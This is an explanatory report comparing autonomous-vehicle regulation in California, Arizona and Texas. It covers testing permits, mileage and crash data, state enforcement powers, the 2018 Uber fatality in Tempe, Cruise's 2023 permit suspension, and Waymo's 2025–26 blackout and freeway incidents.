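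The companies' response after California lifted the ban on April 28, 2026 is better evidence. By mid-August Aurora and Kodiak had permits to test with a safety driver, and Kodiak was running a handful of trucks, mostly around its office (The Next Web, *California’s first self-driving trucks are on the road*, 2026). Kodiak's chief executive called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026). In September the company began hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026). Both companies probably wanted to operate in California earlier, since they applied within months of the ban ending.

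But they have not left Texas, and their most advanced work remains outside California. Kodiak says in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) that it had finished 93% of its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks and aimed to start commercial service by the end of the year. Volvo and its partners also launched a service in Texas in the autumn, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). In California, the Teamsters sued on August 5, asking a court to repeal the truck rules, so a company that moved its main operation there now would take a considerable risk.

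### Tesla runs a different service in each state

Tesla has had a California permit to test with a safety driver since 2014, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, but it launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. At first an employee rode in each car as a monitor. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

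Tesla's Bay Area service began in July 2025 with human drivers using its driver-assistance software. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* calls it a chauffeur service, and the CPUC allows it under an ordinary passenger-carrier permit. Levandowski argued that Uber's cars weren't autonomous because their drivers had to watch the road, and Tesla's service is legal for roughly the same reason. But Tesla sells its software to the public as driver assistance, while Uber was testing prototypes of a car meant to drive itself.

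In early 2026 the DMV said that Tesla had not applied for any further permits. The required mileage is probably not the reason. Tesla reported 438,000 miles without a monitor in Austin in the week to October 18, 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). That is about 63,000 miles a day, and California requires 50,000 in each phase of testing. The safety case and the DMV's review would be a bigger hurdle. Tesla criticized the DMV's draft rules in written comments, which suggests that the rules played some part in its choice to start in Austin. But its headquarters and a large factory are there, so it might have started there anyway.

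Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week across the country from April to June, while Tesla's best week was 558,000. Waymo drove more each week in the Bay Area alone, under California's permits, than Tesla did in all its markets. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Tesla's 438,000 miles did exceed Waymo's weekly average in Austin of about 406,000, but that average was for April to June.

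### Most companies kept their permits

The number of companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California grew after Uber left. The state had 20 permit holders when Uber launched in San Francisco, and Aurora became the 37th in August 2017 (Korosec, *Aurora Is Bringing Self-Driving Cars to Public Roads In California*, 2017). Test mileage rose from about 500,000 to more than 2 million in the following reporting year (CollisionWeek, *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles*, 2019).

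The number of companies with California testing permits later fell. State officials counted 65 in December 2019, though the State Assembly puts the peak at 58. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* lists 30 in March 2025, and there were 36 by June 2026. Some of the companies no longer listed had closed or merged, as Uber's unit did, so the decline doesn't measure how many left for other states.

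The mileage reports also need careful interpretation. Companies drove 9.07 million test miles in California in the year to November 2023, 3.27 million of them driverless, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The following year, the total halved to 4.5 million and driverless miles fell to 553,000, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). In the year to November 2025, the total rose back above 9 million, including 4.19 million driverless miles.

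The DMV's 2024 figure counts only miles driven under testing permits, as *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains, so it does not show that the industry was leaving California. Cruise had stopped driving, and Waymo's trips with paying passengers were not counted because they took place under a deployment permit. According to the State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, far more than the whole industry's test mileage in those years.

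Arizona and Texas don't require companies to report their miles, so they publish no comparable totals. Crash reports give a rough idea of where the cars are. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes to federal regulators from California, 435 from Arizona and 237 from Texas. Those numbers depend on how safely the cars drive as well as how far, but California's lead is too large for differences in safety to be the likely explanation.

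### What else draws a company to a state

Phoenix has little rain and wide, straight streets, which make driving easier for a system that is still learning. This helps explain why Waymo removed its safety drivers there first. San Francisco has hills, fog and crowded streets, so some of the gap between the two launches would have existed even under identical rules.

However, companies with engineers in California have a reason to test there. Aurora's early tests were in Palo Alto, where it had an office, and Kodiak's first California trucks drove around Mountain View. If a developer finds a fault in the morning, its programmers can watch the car by the afternoon. For a company already based in Silicon Valley, that convenience matters much more than a permit fee.

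Once a company's self-driving system works, where it expands depends mostly on where the customers are. Los Angeles and the Bay Area together have about four times as many people as greater Phoenix, and Waymo expanded quickly in both as soon as it could sell rides there. If light regulation were the main draw, Waymo should have grown mostly in Arizona and Texas.

### Did California's delays cost it investment?

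Supporters of Arizona's approach say California's caution drives the industry away. Norman (2025) makes this argument in *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona’s Free-Market Fast Lane*, written for the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix. He writes that companies in California have waited more than two years to launch a service after proposing it, because several agencies have to agree. He says Arizona avoided this and became a national leader, and that 13 companies had obtained permission to operate there by March 2025.

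California had 30 permit holders that same month, but the two counts aren't quite comparable because Arizona doesn't require a filing for cars with a safety driver. Norman gives no figure for investment that California lost. The mileage does support part of his argument. Phoenix had a public driverless service years before San Francisco, and Arizona still has about three times as many Waymo miles per resident as California. California's later start does not seem to have driven the industry away, because Waymo's largest operation is now in the state.

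The argument is stronger for trucks. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) points out that California was the only state with a ban, despite its ports and warehouses. Aurora and Kodiak built their driverless freight businesses in Texas during the ban, and California issued its first heavy-truck permits more than a year after Aurora's first driverless loads. But California lost that work because of an outright ban, and its slow permit system for cars did not have the same effect.

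## What happens in each state when a self-driving car fails?

California can restrict or shut down a company's driverless service within days, while Texas must first give the company time to fix the fault. Arizona can also order a company to stop. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian there in 2018, the governor suspended Uber but did not change the rules for other companies.

### The powers each state has

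Until April 2026, the California DMV's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV penalized two companies this way, Cruise and Pony.ai. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. The car crashed because a tiny rounding error triggered a false diagnostic warning that it was in the wrong place, and the driving system switched off. A federal recall of three cars followed.

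The 2026 rules also let the DMV impose smaller penalties. It can cut the size of a fleet, keep the cars out of an area or off a type of road, limit the hours or weather they drive in, or require a person on board. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data showing how it fixed the problem.

Starting January 1, 2026, according to the Assembly's briefing, California police can also send companies notices of noncompliance for traffic violations. The company normally has 72 hours to forward a notice to the DMV, but only 24 if the officer thinks the car's driving put people in clear danger. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the agency depends on companies to forward the notices they receive.

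Under Arizona's 2021 statute, ADOT can send a company a cease-and-desist letter and, after a hearing, suspend the cars' registrations. The statute doesn't require companies to report operating data regularly, so ADOT has to learn about problems from the police, the press or federal crash reports.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles gained comparable powers on May 28, 2026, but with a higher threshold. It can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization if a car is unsafe and its operation endangers the public, meaning that it has caused or is likely to cause "serious bodily injury". Texas law defines this as an injury that kills, risks death or does lasting damage. The agency says it is unlikely to act on anything less. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes might not meet the threshold, though police can still enforce traffic law on the spot.

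Even when a case qualifies, TxDMV must first notify the company and give it time to correct the problem. If the company certifies a fix, the process can end there. If it doesn't, TxDMV issues a decision, and the company has 10 days to ask for a review before the penalty takes effect. The company can then appeal to the state's administrative court, which must hold a hearing within 60 days of TxDMV's request for one. If the hearing is late, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

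### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes but can't make rules, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

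The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was going 45 mph. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. It also failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to work out where she was going.

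Only 1.2 seconds before the impact, the system recognized that a crash was imminent. By then it could not stop in time, and Uber had designed it to leave hard braking to the operator in the driver's seat when braking could only soften a collision. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber had disabled them while its system was driving because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other.

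The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB's vice chairman noted that she had spent 34% of the trip looking at the phone and had completed the same trip 73 times without trouble. People monitoring a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency.

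The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had originally put two employees in each car, and the second might have noticed an operator using a phone, but Uber dropped the second employee in autumn 2017 so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and fired nine of them.

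The NTSB named two other contributing factors. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and ADOT had exercised "insufficient oversight" of testing.

### Arizona's response

Uber stopped its road tests in every city the day after the crash. A week later, on March 26, Governor Ducey told ADOT to suspend the company's testing in Arizona, which prevented Uber from starting again there. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

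Ducey's suspension applied only to Uber. Any other company could still send out a test car with one person in it without telling the state, as Uber had. The NTSB pointed this out in November 2019, 20 months after the crash. By then, Ducey had set up the Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and suggest policy.

The NTSB advised Arizona to make developers apply before they test. The application would have to explain how the company would manage the risk of crashes and of inattentive operators, and a group of experts would evaluate it before the state granted a permit. Arizona's 2021 statute required neither the application nor the expert review, and it still requires no filing for tests with a licensed driver aboard, such as Uber's in Tempe.

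The NTSB also asked the national association of state motor vehicle agencies to pass the same advice on to every state. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* appears to mark that request as closed in December 2020 but gives no closing date for the two recommendations to Arizona.

### Would a California permit have prevented the death?

California's rules at the time probably would not have prevented Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. California required companies to train their safety drivers, have them actively monitor the car, and test under controlled conditions first. Uber already did much of this, and it also banned drivers from using phones. Its training took at least three weeks and included practice with motorized dummies that stood in for jaywalkers. Trainees had to pass written and driving tests after the second week, then worked with a mentor who had to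 approve them.

Uber held a California testing permit on the night of the crash, so California had already accepted it as fit to test with a safety driver. None of the permit conditions that the NTSB describes would have required Uber to keep a second employee in the car, review its in-car videos or leave the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on.

California's disengagement reports might not have helped either, since a distracted operator takes over less often, which makes the software look better. The NTSB cites a related criticism from researchers Koopman and Osyk that a company could lower its disengagement count by letting the system keep driving when it should hand over.

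Pennsylvania's response to the crash was more specific. State officials told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's methods had strongly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. To test above 25 mph, a company needs either a second operator in the front of the car or one with enhanced training. Uber's car in Tempe had one operator and was going 45 mph. Pennsylvania's scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state asked each of them for more information before granting a permit. That kind of review was more likely to catch Uber's weaknesses. The safety case California has required since April 2026 is closer to Pennsylvania's review than the old California permit was.

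There is little evidence that such reviews reduce crashes, though. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether state rules work, and warned that neither California's approach nor Pennsylvania's was necessarily the best.

### Cruise and the all-or-nothing permit

In August 2023, California's rules gave the DMV too few options for dealing with Cruise. Days after the CPUC let the company expand its paid service in San Francisco to all hours, its cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV could only suspend Cruise's permit or leave it alone. It didn't want to shut the company down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

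On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV accused Cruise of showing officials a video of the crash but pausing it before the dragging, and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24.

Arizona suspended Uber 8 days after its crash, while California took 22 days to suspend Cruise, so California doesn't look stricter on speed alone. But Cruise would have had to satisfy the DMV before running driverless cars in California again, and it never did. The DMV also held Cruise's conduct after the crash against it. A company with a California permit has to keep the agency's trust, whereas Arizona had no similar review that could have counted against Uber.

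### Waymo in the blackout and on the freeways

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. The California State Assembly reports that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one of those calls was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

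California had already put part of the remedy into law in 2024, after earlier complaints from San Francisco's emergency services. The statute requires companies to run a dedicated phone line for emergency crews. It also requires a way for those crews to move a car or have the company move it. The phone line requirement took effect on July 1, 2026, and staff who can see what the car is doing must now answer within 30 seconds.

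The new immobilization reports should help too, because the DMV had been learning about stranded cars from social media and the news. But if a similar blackout happened again, the reports could still leave out many of the stops. A stop counts only if a person has to drive or retrieve the car, and Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depots during the earlier blackout.

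In November 2026, the DMV used its new power to restrict Waymo's service over its freeway driving. Waymo cars had entered construction zones on May 18, and the company paused its freeway rides nationwide while it worked on the problem. Its June recall report described more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The recall covered nearly 4,000 cars (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Freeway rides resumed in late July.

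On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", and it told the public about the ban six days later.

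Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the freeway ban will last until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The cars can still carry passengers on city streets. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo also plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained person in the car. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to suspend the whole driverless service or negotiate a voluntary limit, as it did with Cruise.

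California's closer supervision did not prevent the second round of incidents. The DMV had imposed restrictions after May 18 and Waymo had changed its software, but Waymo's cars drove into a work zone again within four months of returning to the freeways. The DMV could, however, respond within a week, before anyone was hurt.

The ban also affected other states. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Austin and Miami, although California's order has no force there. Cruise did much the same in 2023. It makes sense for a company that runs similar software everywhere to fix a fault everywhere, but Waymo can resume freeway rides in Phoenix or Austin whenever it decides to, without waiting for the California DMV.

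### Austin's complaints

Austin collects and publishes reports about self-driving cars from residents and emergency crews, but it can't make rules in response. The most serious complaints have come from its school district, which reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses in the 2025–26 school year. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while buses were picking up and dropping off children.

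The school district asked Waymo to limit its hours because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Waymo declined, and in December 2025 it recalled its software through NHTSA to fix the problem. Neither the district nor the city could compel it to do more. TxDMV could not yet enforce its new authorization rules, so for most of that school year no Texas agency could have ordered the limited hours. California's DMV can now impose that kind of restriction, and TxDMV has been able to since May 28. But even though a car that passes a stopped school bus could well kill a child, TxDMV would first have to give Waymo time to correct the fault.

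Two other incidents came just before that date. In March 2026 a Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane, and in April another drove into flood water, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles over the flooding problem. Robotaxis had also blocked emergency crews, and EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) presents the new Texas rules as a result of such incidents. But the legislature passed the law in 2025, so the 2026 incidents can't explain it.

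TxDMV does not appear to have suspended or restricted any company yet. It has had that power for only six months, which is too short to tell whether the high threshold keeps it from acting.

### Why crash counts can't rank the states

California has had 1,352 reported crashes since 2021, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, mainly because more of the driving happens there. A fair comparison would use crashes per mile driven.

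The available mileage is too incomplete to give correct crash rates for the three states. The nearest available figures are Waymo's own, up to June 2026, while the crashes involve every company. Waymo's figures leave out Cruise's driving in San Francisco, Tesla's in Austin and the driverless trucks on Texas highways, as well as Waymo's own service in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio. Dividing the crashes by these miles gives about 9 crashes per million miles in California, 5 in Arizona and 11 in Texas, which wrongly makes Arizona look safest and Texas most dangerous.

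A crash that scrapes a bumper also counts the same as one that causes a serious injury. The California State Assembly says that 218 of the crashes reported nationally caused injuries, 183 of them minor and seven serious, and that two people died. Many of the crashes may not be the robotaxi's fault. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of those reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022, and in many of these a human driver may have run into the back of a self-driving car. But a robotaxi can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no good reason. NHTSA investigated Cruise for such braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

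Waymo publishes crash rates that account for mileage. Potter reports its claim of 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human drivers, but those figures don't compare states. A comparison between states would have to account for San Francisco's more difficult streets, and it would cover only one company, probably the most careful one. The federal reports began three years after the death in Tempe, so Arizona's 435 crashes don't include it.
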